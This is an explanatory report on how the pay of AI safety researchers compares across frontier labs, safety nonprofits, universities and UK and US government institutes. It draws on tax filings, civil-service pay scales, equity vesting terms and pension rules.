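# What the data show about AI safety researchers' pay in labs, nonprofits, universities and government

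## Who is being compared and what counts as pay

An AI safety researcher is someone whose main job is technical research on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. This can include testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, or designing checks to catch a system acting against its operators' wishes. The field is small, and its employers pay in different ways. Companies give out shares, charities rely on grants, universities have salary scales, and civil services have grades. No single dataset covers all these employers, so comparing pay in companies with pay elsewhere requires combining sources that count different people and different kinds of pay.

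### Four groups of employers

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their safety researchers work alongside the staff who build and sell those models. Among nonprofits, METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and publishes risk assessments, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that nobody fully trusts. University safety researchers are professors, postdocs and research staff at places such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The best-known government employer is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

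The groups overlap. Professors take leave to work at labs, and AISI's *Careers* page mentions staff on secondment and consulting contracts, whose benefits may differ from those of regular employees. A person can do government research while a university or company still pays their salary.

### A job without an occupational code

Government statisticians sort workers by occupation but have no separate category for AI safety researchers. The broadest US source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a twice-yearly survey of employers. It classifies workers under the Standard Occupational Classification by the work they do, regardless of their degree.

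The nearest occupational code is 15-1221, computer and information research scientists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* profile, the occupation also includes people who design programming languages, robots and computer hardware. It covered about 40,300 US jobs in 2024. The federal government accounted for 29% of them and software publishers, probably the closest industry to a frontier lab, for 6%. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of company staffing to suggest that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, who would have little effect on statistics for the whole occupation.

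Job titles are not much help for identifying safety researchers. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, part of a US government database of occupations, places machine learning research scientists, cybersecurity research scientists and computer science professors under the same code. A safety researcher employed as a "research engineer" could just as plausibly be classified as a software developer.

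This will not change soon. Under the timetable in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, officials will announce new codes in 2027 and agencies will adopt them from 2028. Meanwhile, the 2018 codes stay in force, and the Department of Labor's *FINAL OEWS Technical Release Notes for July 2026 Wage Year* applies them to official wage data through June 2027. Even with a dedicated code, a sudden rise in pay would show up late, because statisticians pool three years of survey data for each estimate. The data can also obscure differences among high salaries. In the survey rounds of November 2019 and May 2020, statisticians sorted most private-sector pay into twelve brackets, the highest of which began at $239,200 a year and had no ceiling, so salaries of $250,000 and $900,000 went into the same bracket.

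The word "safety" is also ambiguous, because technology companies use it for the work of keeping abuse off their products. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* works on a round-the-clock rota, handling user reports, fraud and other urgent cases. The company wants at least five years in content moderation, investigations or similar work. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* is closer to research, because the analyst tests models before launch. But the job is on the team that enforces Anthropic's usage policies, and the company looks for experience in trust and safety or content operations. Neither post is a safety research job under the definition above, though the Anthropic one is arguable.

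Job boards also group safety research with other work. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists another Anthropic enforcement job, on violence and extremism, under "AI safety & policy". Anyone who collects salaries by searching for "safety" will include jobs like these and get an average across different occupations.

Counting by organisation has a similar weakness. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tallies the field's organisations and staff. In a comment on it, an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge said the centre was listed with 25 full-time equivalents. The employee guessed that maybe a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI, and that the rest covered ethics and the humanities.

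### The parts of pay

Base salary is fixed yearly cash pay, excluding bonus, equity and benefits. A bonus is additional cash, which may depend on performance or be paid once when an employee joins. Equity is a claim on the company's value given as pay, such as shares, promises of shares, or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price.

Employers also pay into pensions, on very different terms. METR matches its employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary. Other benefits include health insurance, parental leave and catered dinners. Most people comparing offers estimate the value of the insurance but leave out the dinners.

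AISI's technical staff receive a civil-service base salary plus a technical talent allowance, a cash supplement paid in the same paycheck. A comparison with a lab's base salary has to include the allowance, since both are regular cash pay. The employer's pension contribution, about 29%, applies to the base salary alone, so it is a smaller share of total cash pay. For example, a hypothetical employee with £60,000 in base salary and £40,000 in allowance would get an employer contribution of £17,382, or about 17% of their cash pay.

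Employees usually gain ownership of the equity they are granted gradually, through a vesting schedule that commonly runs for four years in technology start-ups. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, published by Carta, a firm that administers company shareholdings, describes the traditional start, in which nothing vests for a year and then the first 25% does. That one-year wait is known as the cliff.

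Some labs have shortened or removed the waiting period before new employees' equity starts to vest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait. xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), citing the same Journal report, said OpenAI wanted new employees to be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. Even without the wait, a grant can still take years to vest in full.

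### Adding it up

With one equity grant that vests evenly, the sum is:

**Yearly total compensation = base salary + bonus + (value of equity grant ÷ years of vesting) + employer benefits**

In this invented example, a researcher has one offer from a frontier lab and one from a nonprofit, each with a base salary of $300,000. The lab also offers 12,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. At the grant-day price of $100 each, the shares are worth $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year.

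| Invented example, US dollars a year | Lab offer | Nonprofit offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base salary | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Bonus | 30,000 | 0 |
| Equity (1,200,000 ÷ 4) | 300,000 | 0 |
| Employer benefits | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total compensation** | **670,000** | **340,000** |

If the share price doubles to $200 just after the grant and stays there, the researcher's 3,000 shares a year are worth $600,000, and the lab total rises to $970,000. If the price instead halves to $50, the year's shares are worth $150,000, and the total falls to $520,000. The nonprofit job pays $340,000 throughout. Under the same contract, the lab job therefore pays about 2.9 times as much if the share price doubles, 2.0 times if it stays at $100, and 1.5 times if it halves.

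Options vary more in value than shares do. If the lab had granted options to buy shares at $100 and the price fell to $50, the researcher would gain nothing by using them, because the shares would cost more than they were worth. A vesting cliff also affects how much a researcher receives. Someone who left after eight months would keep no shares under a one-year cliff, but would keep 2,000 shares, worth $200,000 at the original price, under monthly vesting with no cliff.

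Valuing share grants requires a share price, but many AI companies' shares do not trade on an exchange. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November as the company prepared to list, stated that its Class A shares had never had a public market and estimated an opening price of $70 to $78. The top of that range is 11% above the bottom, so even then a fixed number of shares had no single agreed value. Before a listing, employees have to rely on the price in a funding round, a company valuation or an occasional sale of staff shares. They may also be unable to sell vested shares.

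### Advertised, offered, received and spent

People use the word "pay" for at least four quantities. Advertised pay is what an employer publishes before it knows whom it will hire, often as a range with a minimum and maximum. Advertisements tend to leave equity vague. OpenAI's advertisement for the safety response analyst, for example, gives a range in dollars followed by "Offers Equity", with no value attached. Offered pay is the package an employer offers a particular person. Pay received in a year is what reaches the employee in those twelve months, including any shares that vest, at their value when they vest. Cost to the employer includes payroll taxes, benefits and stock-based compensation expense, an accounting cost for equity that is usually based on the shares' value when the company granted them.

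For the invented lab job, these figures can differ widely. The lab might advertise $250,000 to $350,000 plus equity, then offer a package worth $670,000. If the share price doubles before any shares vest, the researcher receives $970,000 in the first full year, counting benefits. The lab's accounts would still show a cost of about $670,000 plus payroll taxes, because the equity expense stays at $300,000. A researcher who starts in July would receive roughly half the yearly figure in that calendar year under the same offer.

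Official wage statistics use another definition of pay. The Bureau's survey counts base pay, commissions and production bonuses as wages, but not other bonuses or the cost of benefits. Equity does not appear in its published definition. By that measure, the invented lab and nonprofit jobs would both pay about $300,000.

Press reports can confuse wages with an employer's spending on personnel. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gave a monthly figure for each employee and called it "wages", but the summary below it was about the company's personnel spending. Dividing that spending by headcount does not show what a typical employee took home.

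### Averages and gaps

The mean is total pay divided by the number of people. The median is the middle value, with half the people above it and half below. The mean is well above the median when a few people earn far more than the rest. In a hypothetical team of five who earn $300,000, $320,000, $340,000, $360,000 and $1,680,000, the median is $340,000 and the mean is $600,000, though nobody on the team earns close to that much.

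Even careful publishers confuse the mean and the median. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* page for computer and information research scientists gives $140,910 as what workers earned "on average" in 2024, but the table beneath labels the same figure as the median. The confusion matters more when the two sides of a comparison use different averages. Dividing a company's total pay bill by its headcount produces a mean, whereas salary surveys often publish medians. If a handful of very large equity grants had raised a lab's mean, comparing it with a university's median would exaggerate the difference in pay.

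A pay gap is the difference or ratio between what comparable people are paid in two sectors, and any report of one should state how pay is measured. The two invented offers have the same base salary, but their total compensation differs by $330,000, a ratio of about two to one. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its list of benefits does not include equity, so there could be a large gap in total compensation even if that description is accurate.

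The main kinds of source differ in which quantity they record:

| Source type | Quantity it records |
|---|---|
| Form 990, the yearly public return of most US tax-exempt organisations | Pay received in a year, for leaders and some top earners |
| Government pay bands, the published minimum and maximum for each grade | Pay advertised |
| University salary surveys | Pay received, usually base salary only and often for a nine-month teaching year |
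| Public university payrolls | Pay received in a year |
| Company accounts | Cost to the employer |
| US work-visa records | Pay offered, usually base salary only |
| Self-reported pay | Pay offered or pay received, depending on what the person enters |
| Job postings | Pay advertised |
| Official occupational statistics | Pay received, as a wage rate without benefits or most bonuses |

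## Tax filings of safety nonprofits

US nonprofits report pay on Form 990, a tax filing to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). These figures come from payroll records, so they are more reliable than advertised salary ranges or survey answers. But the form leaves out most ordinary staff, and the amount listed next to a job title can omit much of what the person earned that year.

### Who appears on the form

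Most tax-exempt organisations that take in at least $200,000 in a year or hold at least $500,000 in assets must file the full Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) specify whose pay goes in Part VII, the compensation table. Pay from related organisations counts towards the pay thresholds for listing employees.

| Group | Who must appear | Pay threshold |
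|---|---|---:|
| Officers, directors and trustees | Everyone who served during the year | None |
| Key employees | Up to 20 people with wide responsibility | Over $150,000 |
| Highest-compensated employees | The top five outside the groups above | Over $100,000 |
| Former officers, key employees and top earners | Some of those from the previous five years' returns | Over $100,000 |
| Former directors and trustees | Those still receiving pay for that past role | Over $10,000 |

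To count as a key employee, a person must earn more than $150,000 and also have influence comparable to an officer's, manage at least a tenth of the organisation, or control at least a tenth of its budget. In one of the IRS examples, a cardiologist who runs a major department has enough responsibility to qualify, but a hospital radiologist who supervises nobody does not.

Most research scientists are not officers, directors or key employees, so a nonprofit's tax filing has to list their pay only if they are among its five highest-paid other employees. A nonprofit that employed thirty of them at $250,000 each might have to list only five, while a nonprofit with six employees in total could list everyone.

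### How the form divides pay

Part VII has three pay columns. Column D is for wages from the organisation itself. The amount comes from the employee's W-2, the wage statement that US employers issue each year, and includes salary, bonuses and any money the employee chose to put into a retirement plan. Column E is for wages from related organisations, although the filer can leave out any that paid the person less than $10,000.

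Column F lists other compensation, including employer retirement contributions and health benefits of any size. Most other benefits are included only if a single item is worth at least $10,000.

A worked example in the IRS instructions shows how the exceptions reduce reported pay. An officer receives $110,000 in wages from organisation X, plus $5,000 in retirement contributions, $5,000 in health benefits and $4,500 in dependent care and life insurance. A related organisation, Y, pays the same officer $21,000 in wages, adds $1,000 to a retirement plan and covers $5,000 of tuition. Of the $151,500 total, X reports $142,000, with $110,000 in column D, $21,000 in column E and $11,000 in column F. X leaves out the dependent care, life insurance and tuition because each is worth less than $10,000.

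The missing $9,500 also keeps the officer off Schedule J, an attachment with more detail on people whose three columns add up to more than $150,000. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule J (Form 990)* (2024), filers split wages into base pay, bonuses (including signing bonuses) and other payments, such as severance. Deferred pay and untaxed benefits have their own columns. Schedule J also includes the small benefits left out of Part VII, so a person's total can be higher on Schedule J than in Part VII.

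Adding up several years of tax returns can count deferred pay twice. If an executive starts in July and will receive $50,000 for staying five years, the employer reports $5,000 as deferred pay in the first calendar year and $10,000 in each of the next four, then reports the full $50,000 when it pays the money in year six. The six returns together show $95,000 for a $50,000 payment. The final column of Schedule J shows the $45,000 already reported on earlier returns, and subtracting it removes the double count.

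Nonprofits also report on the schedule whether anyone received equity-based pay. A nonprofit has no shares of its own, but it can own part of a company and pay its staff in that company's shares. For a nonprofit with no such arrangement, the three columns of Part VII together come close to total compensation.

### METR's first return

METR's 2024 return is a good test of how much the second column matters. *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, lists eleven paid people and one unpaid director. METR's surplus for the year was $5,404,631, which equalled its net assets at the end of the year, so it had started the year with no net assets, as a new organisation does.

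| Role at METR, 2024 | From METR ($) | From related organisations ($) | Other ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical staff | 243,560 | 0 | 0 | 243,560 |
| COO and treasurer | 230,384 | 0 | 630 | 231,014 |
| Technical staff | 226,183 | 0 | 4,948 | 231,131 |
| Technical staff | 215,587 | 0 | 5,048 | 220,635 |
| CEO/COO | 190,395 | 52,375 | 6,849 | 249,619 |
| Technical staff | 184,335 | 84,127 | 5,993 | 274,455 |
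| CTO/CEO | 172,737 | 75,637 | 6,416 | 254,790 |
| Policy staff | 167,556 | 84,123 | 7,358 | 259,037 |
| Technical staff | 160,170 | 67,212 | 6,486 | 233,868 |
| Technical staff | 144,693 | 0 | 7,674 | 152,367 |
| Secretary and treasurer | 141,577 | 94,127 | 630 | 236,334 |

In the METR column alone, pay ranges from about $142,000 to $244,000, with a median of $184,335. When all three columns are added together, the median is $236,334, or 28% higher, and ten of the eleven people received between $220,000 and $275,000. The other person, a member of technical staff, received $152,367 with no related pay and may have worked for only part of the year.

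The six people with related pay received $457,601 of it in total. ProPublica's summary does not identify the payer, but it was probably the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests. METR began as an ARC project named ARC Evals and later became independent, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Lucido's *ALIGNMENT RESEARCH CENTER*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofit pay, also lists three of the six among ARC's paid people for 2023.

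Grant records are also consistent with ARC having paid the $457,601. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* lists a single grant by ARC in 2024, of $4.5 million. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists ARC among METR's funders that year and puts METR's largest grant at just over $4.5 million. None of this proves that ARC paid the six people, but it seems the most likely source. The simplest explanation is that they were on ARC's payroll for the first months of 2024 and moved to METR's when the new organisation was ready.

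Ignoring the second column, which lists pay from related organizations, can make a raise look like a cut. The person who was METR's CTO/CEO in 2024 received $224,576 in wages from ARC in 2023. The column for pay from METR itself lists $172,737 for 2024, an apparent drop of 23%. With the related pay included, their wages rose 11% to $248,374.

METR reported about $1.1 million in executive compensation and $3.0 million in other salaries on its return. The eleven people in the table account for roughly half of the combined total. The rest went to staff whose pay the form did not require METR to list individually.

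### Pay at five other nonprofits

Tax filing data are also available for other safety nonprofits. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* covers Redwood's returns from 2021 to 2024. Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives rounded figures for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco group that does research and promotes safety standards. Lucido's *FAR AI INC* covers FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, posts its returns on its own. MIRI's latest, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), covers the 2024 calendar year.

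The figures below combine all three pay columns, except MIRI's, which are wages alone. The ARC and FAR.AI figures are for 2023, and Lucido's entries for those two groups have no job titles. Of the five groups, only Redwood has entries that mark people who left during the year, so the other groups' rows could also include part-year pay.

| Nonprofit and year | Role | Filed pay ($) | Part year |
|---|---|---:|---|
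| Redwood Research, 2024 | Chief scientist | 322,610 | |
| | CEO and director | 283,465 | |
| | Technical staff | 145,529 | Until July |
| Center for AI Safety, 2024 | Executive director | 321,000 | |
| | Policy lead | 213,000 | |
| | Research engineer | 192,000 | |
| | Director (operations) | 168,000 | |
| | Project manager | 164,000 | |
| | Research engineer | 153,000 | |
| | Research engineer | 144,000 | |
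| FAR.AI, 2023 | Highest-paid person listed | 167,857 | |
| | Second-highest | 150,056 | |
| | Third-highest | 115,705 | |
| ARC, 2023 | Highest-paid person listed | 304,232 | |
| | Later METR's CTO/CEO | 230,565 | |
| | Third-highest | 226,837 | |
| | Later METR technical staff | 199,752 | |
| | Later METR's secretary and treasurer | 151,707 | |
| MIRI, 2024 | Eleven leaders and staff | 159,868 to 599,970 (median 219,947) | |

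Pay for technical work varies a good deal between these groups. The three research engineers at the Center for AI Safety received between $144,000 and $192,000 in 2024. At METR, five of the six technical staff on the list received more than $220,000, and Redwood's chief scientist received more than $320,000. Some of this variation must reflect seniority, which job titles show poorly. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, was a "member of technical staff" the year before, on almost exactly the same pay.

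MIRI paid one person $599,970 in wages, about twice the next-highest amount of $296,735. This raises the mean for the eleven people listed to about $248,000, compared with a median of about $220,000. MIRI also reported $611,866 in other compensation for the group, including three amounts above $100,000, far more than health insurance and retirement contributions would normally cost. A comparison of wages alone would therefore miss a sizeable part of MIRI's pay.

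Lucido reports that top pay at the Center for AI Safety rose 45%, from $221,000 in 2023 to $321,000 in 2024. But it compares the highest amount in each year, and those amounts could belong to two different people.

Comparing wages across tax returns can be misleading. Redwood's returns report wages of $56,250 each for three leaders in 2021, its first year, and about $274,000 each for the same three in 2022. It is much more likely that Redwood paid them for only a few months of 2021 than that it gave them a fivefold raise.

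Counting only wages from Redwood itself, the median for its listed staff fell from $274,361 in 2022 to $178,673 in 2023, probably in part because four of the nine paid people on the 2023 list were technical staff who left during the year and three others received part of their pay from a related organisation. One of those three was the board chair, whose wages from Redwood fell by a third to $183,333. The related organisation paid the chair another $91,091, bringing the total to $274,424, which is $63 more than in 2022.

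Scaling part-year wages up to a full year is unreliable because the return does not give exact leaving dates, and the totals could include severance or unused holiday. The technical staff member who left in July 2024 had $141,452 in wages, equivalent to about $242,000 a year if they worked seven full months. That may be close to their actual salary. One person who left in July 2023 had $197,187 in wages, which scales up to $338,000 on the same assumption, but they had received only $212,252 in 2022. Either they got a very large raise, 2022 was also a part year, or the 2023 figure includes a payment on leaving.

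### Kidd's collection and the missing staff

Ryan Kidd assembled a much larger set of these filings for a salary review at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. He used ProPublica's database to collect the pay that AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared for 2019 to 2023. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit, which he did not regard as a safety nonprofit and whose best-paid people worked for a company. He kept the staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, although its highest earners, too, were probably on a separate company's payroll.

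Kidd found that these organisations paid well, but that groups of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs. The filings support this. In 2023 Redwood's revenue was $10.0 million and FAR.AI's was $8.1 million. Redwood's CEO received $282,422 across the three columns, while the highest-paid person on FAR.AI's list received $167,857. Kidd suspected that funding explained most such differences and that uneven pay policies were another possible cause.

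The most common value in his data for 2023 was about $178,000. He thought the amounts followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of pay form a bell curve and a few high earners stretch out the upper end. In such a distribution, the median is higher than the most common value by a factor of e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the median would be about $195,000.

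Kidd knew that many people earning under $100,000 were missing from his data. He argued that this did not seem to change the yearly medians much, because the amounts he had fitted that smooth curve. But the form also leaves out people who earn more than $100,000.

If a nonprofit had twenty researchers, with pay rising in steps of $10,000 from $110,000 to $300,000, their median pay would be $205,000. If none of them were an officer or a key employee, the form would show only the top five, who earn $260,000 to $300,000. The median of those five would be $280,000, which is 37% above the median for all twenty. Amounts like these, pooled from many organisations, could still form a smooth curve, but it would describe the people listed and give little information about everyone else.

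MIRI's return is an example. It had 28 employees during 2024, and 15 people received more than $100,000, but the table gives wages for only 11 of them. MIRI spent $4,895,175 on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $175,000 per employee. That is well below the $219,947 median for listed wages, even though it includes benefits and payroll taxes. Part-year staff lower the average somewhat, but the table's omission of lower-paid employees probably explains much of the difference.

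Other errors understate pay. Without corrections for departures and related pay, a collection like Kidd's would show far less than a year's pay for several people in Redwood's 2023 figures. The two kinds of error could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The $178,000 is best read as the most common amount on the lists, which favour leaders and top earners, so it is a poor estimate of what a typical nonprofit safety researcher earned.

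The rules on whose pay must be listed barely distort the figures for a very small organisation. Redwood reported about $742,000 in executive compensation and other salaries for 2024, and the three paid people on its list account for nearly all of it. Larger organisations list a smaller share of their staff, so a median taken across many organisations mixes almost complete payrolls with a few of the highest-paid staff from larger ones.

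### Late returns and groups that never file

Pay figures from Form 990 are published late. An officer signed MIRI's 2024 return on 7 November 2025, so the pay in it was between ten and 22 months old when it became public. Because salaries in the field change quickly, this delay probably makes nonprofit pay look lower than it is now. Comparing a 2024 filing with a lab's 2026 job advertisement would therefore exaggerate the pay gap.

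Benefits can also change after the year a return covers. METR's current 8% retirement match would be worth up to $16,000 a year on a salary of $200,000. Filers must report employer contributions in the "other" column, but nobody listed on METR's 2024 return had more than $7,674 there. The match may be newer than the return, or the people listed may not have used all of it.

Young organisations can be even harder to find. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund before incorporating in October of that year, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity handles a project's money and legal duties. The project's pay is then reported on the sponsor's return, so a search for the project's name would find nothing. The return names the project's researchers only if they are among the sponsor's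 five highest-paid employees.

Tax filings can also omit the salaries of staff on loan. If a company lends a researcher to a nonprofit free of charge and keeps paying their usual salary, the IRS tells the nonprofit not to report that salary, provided the company does not treat it as a donation. A nonprofit with several people on loan from industry could therefore appear to have lower running costs and lower pay than it really does.

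Form 990 is for organisations exempt from US income tax, so for-profit evaluation companies do not file it. UK bodies such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, generally do not file it either. A foreign organisation with a US exemption can skip the full form if its US receipts are normally $50,000 or less and it does no significant work in the US.

UK accounts are much less precise about pay. Larger charities state their total staff costs and average headcount, and they count the employees earning more than £60,000 in bands of £10,000. A reader can work out an average cost per employee, much as with MIRI's return, but usually cannot tell what a particular job pays, because the bands do not include names or job titles. Small companies that are not charities can publish even less, often just the average number of employees.

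### OpenAI's 2016 return

Form 990 once disclosed researchers' pay at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and is now a frontier lab. Its return for 2016 showed that a top researcher received more than $1.9 million. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, which relayed the New York Times's reading of the return, added that another expert received more than $800,000 for part of a year. OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including over $7 million on salaries and benefits.

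Those sums are far above any pay reported in the safety nonprofits' returns for 2023 and 2024. They are also evidence that nonprofits can pay more than charities usually do, at least when donors are willing to pay for scarce researchers.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and moved its researchers there. Its nonprofit still files tax returns, including OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) for 2024, but the list of top earners covers the nonprofit's own employees. Pay from a related company appears only for people already on that list, so a researcher who works solely for the for-profit arm does not normally appear, however much they earn.

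## Published pay scales at government institutes

Government pay scales cover every grade and are more up to date than the tax returns of US nonprofits, which record what a few people received a year or two earlier. This is because civil services usually publish a salary range before they fill a job. The scales do not show where in the range each employee is paid. The UK, US and EU institutes also structure pay differently, so their headline salaries do not all include the same components.

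### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has five technical levels, numbered 3 to 7, with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The figures below come from its *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advertisement for researchers and engineers. The last column applies AISI's 28.97% pension contribution rate to the base salary.

| Level, August 2026 | Base salary (£) | Technical talent allowance (£) | Total cash pay (£) | Employer pension contribution (£) |
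|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 39,850 | 25,150–35,150 | 65,000–75,000 | 11,545 |
| 4 | 47,355 | 37,645–47,645 | 85,000–95,000 | 13,719 |
| 5 | 61,620 | 43,380–53,380 | 105,000–115,000 | 17,851 |
| 6 | 74,605 | 50,395–60,395 | 125,000–135,000 | 21,613 |
| 7 | 74,605 | 70,395 | 145,000 | 21,613 |

AISI uses "take-home salary" to mean base plus allowance, before tax. Each level has a single base salary, so any difference in cash pay between two people on the same level comes from the allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so someone who moves up from the top of Level 6 gets another £10,000 a year in cash but no increase in the employer's pension contribution.

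The allowance lets AISI pay researchers on a middle-ranking civil-service base more than many senior managers in government earn. The UK government's *SCS Pay 2026-27 Practitioner Guide* (2026) sets a range of £86,000 to £117,800 for Pay Band 1, the lowest band of the Senior Civil Service, from April 2026. The Level 7 base is £11,395 below the bottom of that range, but total cash pay at Level 7 is £27,200 above the top.

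The civil service already had a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) places its research jobs outside that framework too, saying they need deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety. AISI does not restrict how staff spend the allowance.

### What the pension adds

The split between base and allowance matters most for the pension. In 2025, the £145,000 at Level 7 consisted of £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance, as in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an AISI advertisement from that year. The employer's contribution was:

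**£68,770 × 28.97% = £19,923**

Cash pay plus the employer's pension contribution therefore comes to £164,923. If the same rate had applied to the full £145,000, the contribution would have been £42,007, so leaving the allowance out of the pension calculation saved the employer about £22,000 a year.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advertisement lists a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000 salary. AISI's other advertisements state that the rate applies to base salary, which was £42,495 for this job, so the contribution should have been £12,311. Most likely, someone or a recruitment system multiplied the rate by the wrong salary. Anyone who copied the £24,624 would overstate total compensation by about £12,300.

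The contribution also measures the employer's cost, which can differ from what the pension is worth to the employee. AISI staff can join a defined-benefit scheme, which promises a retirement income based on salary and years of service. In alpha, the main civil-service scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to the yearly pension, which then rises with prices. A year on a base of £68,770 would add about £1,595 a year to a researcher's retirement income. Employees also pay in. The pension may be worth more than a similar sum in a private pension pot to someone who expects to stay in Britain and draw it, but a 28-year-old who plans to leave for California after two years might place little value on it.

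Including employer pension contributions also narrows AISI's lead over senior civil-service pay, from £27,200 to about £14,700. A manager at the £117,800 maximum of Pay Band 1 has no technical allowance, so the whole salary is pensionable. At the same 28.97% rate, the employer would contribute £34,127, for a total of £151,927, compared with £166,613 at AISI's Level 7 in August 2026.

### Three years of unchanged totals

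AISI's cash bands have not changed since 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) gives £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6, the same limits as in August 2026. That advertisement does not list Level 7, but one that the job board Jobijoba had online by April 2025 does, at the same £145,000 as now. AISI may have added Level 7 between the two advertisements, or it may have had no post at that level to fill in 2024.

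The base salaries in those totals have risen twice. The middle column of figures below comes from the AI Security Institute's job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed to applicants on 7 June 2026.

| Level | Base, 2024–25 (£) | Base, early June 2026 (£) | Base, August 2026 (£) | Rise over the period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 35,720 | 37,150 | 39,850 | 11.6% |
| 4 | 42,495 | 44,195 | 47,355 | 11.4% |
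| 5 | 55,805 | 58,040 | 61,620 | 10.4% |
| 6 and 7 | 68,770 | 71,525 | 74,605 | 8.5% |

AISI raised base salaries by about a tenth between 2024 and 2026, but it cut the allowance for new recruits by the same number of pounds, so the totals stayed the same. At Level 7, the base rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by £5,835. The only gain was in the pension, where the employer's contribution rose by £1,690 a year. Because prices rose over the same period, the cash on offer bought less in 2026 than in 2024.

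The pension rate went up as well. A 2024 advertisement from the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, offered a senior research scientist at least £105,000, of which £54,710 was base salary, plus an employer pension contribution of £14,771, or 27% of the base. A recruit at the bottom of Level 5 in August 2026 would get the same £105,000 in cash, but the pension contribution would be £17,851, or 21% higher.

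These comparisons cover the terms offered to new recruits. Job advertisements would not show whether existing staff had received raises within a level or moved up a level.

### Starting pay and senior exceptions

The full salary range in an AISI advertisement can be a poor guide to the likely salary. The June 2026 advertisement for researchers who study whether AI systems hide their reasoning lists all five levels, but AISI expects to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates. The midpoint of the full range is £105,000, while the midpoint of Level 4 is £90,000. Taking the midpoint of the advertised minimum and maximum would therefore overestimate the likely salary by about 17%.

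Starting pay may be lower still. In both the 2024 senior research scientist advertisement and the later research scientist one, AISI tells new entrants to expect the minimum of the pay band. It may not apply this condition strictly, because the condition is common in civil-service advertisements and AISI also tells applicants that pay depends on experience and the scope of the role. If AISI did apply it strictly, a new Level 4 researcher would start on £85,000.

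The top of AISI's standard pay scale is £145,000, but this may not be the highest salary at the institute. AISI says "most offers" fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and it did not publish an upper limit. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) gives £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual pay for senior technical staff and adds that AISI would consider more for this job. The director would lead one of three technical teams and needed experience at the level of a senior industry researcher or the head of an academic lab.

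Other parts of government have offered more for AI jobs. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) reported on a post to promote and coordinate the use of AI across departments. The maximum salary is £18,000 above Level 7, but this is a management job, so it is not evidence of what safety researchers earn.

### CAISI and the US federal scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the US Department of Commerce. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15. NIST uses its own Alternative Personnel Management System, which groups those grades into five broad bands and ties raises to performance. Scientists and engineers are on its ZP career path.

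CAISI recruits experienced researchers into bands ZP-IV and ZP-V. For a research scientist post on its Applied Systems team, NIST required a year of specialised experience in either band. For band IV, this had to be equivalent to at least GS-12 and include a record of peer-reviewed research. For band V, it had to be equivalent to GS-14, and the applicant had to have designed and led AI evaluation research. NIST did not accept education as a substitute for experience in either band.

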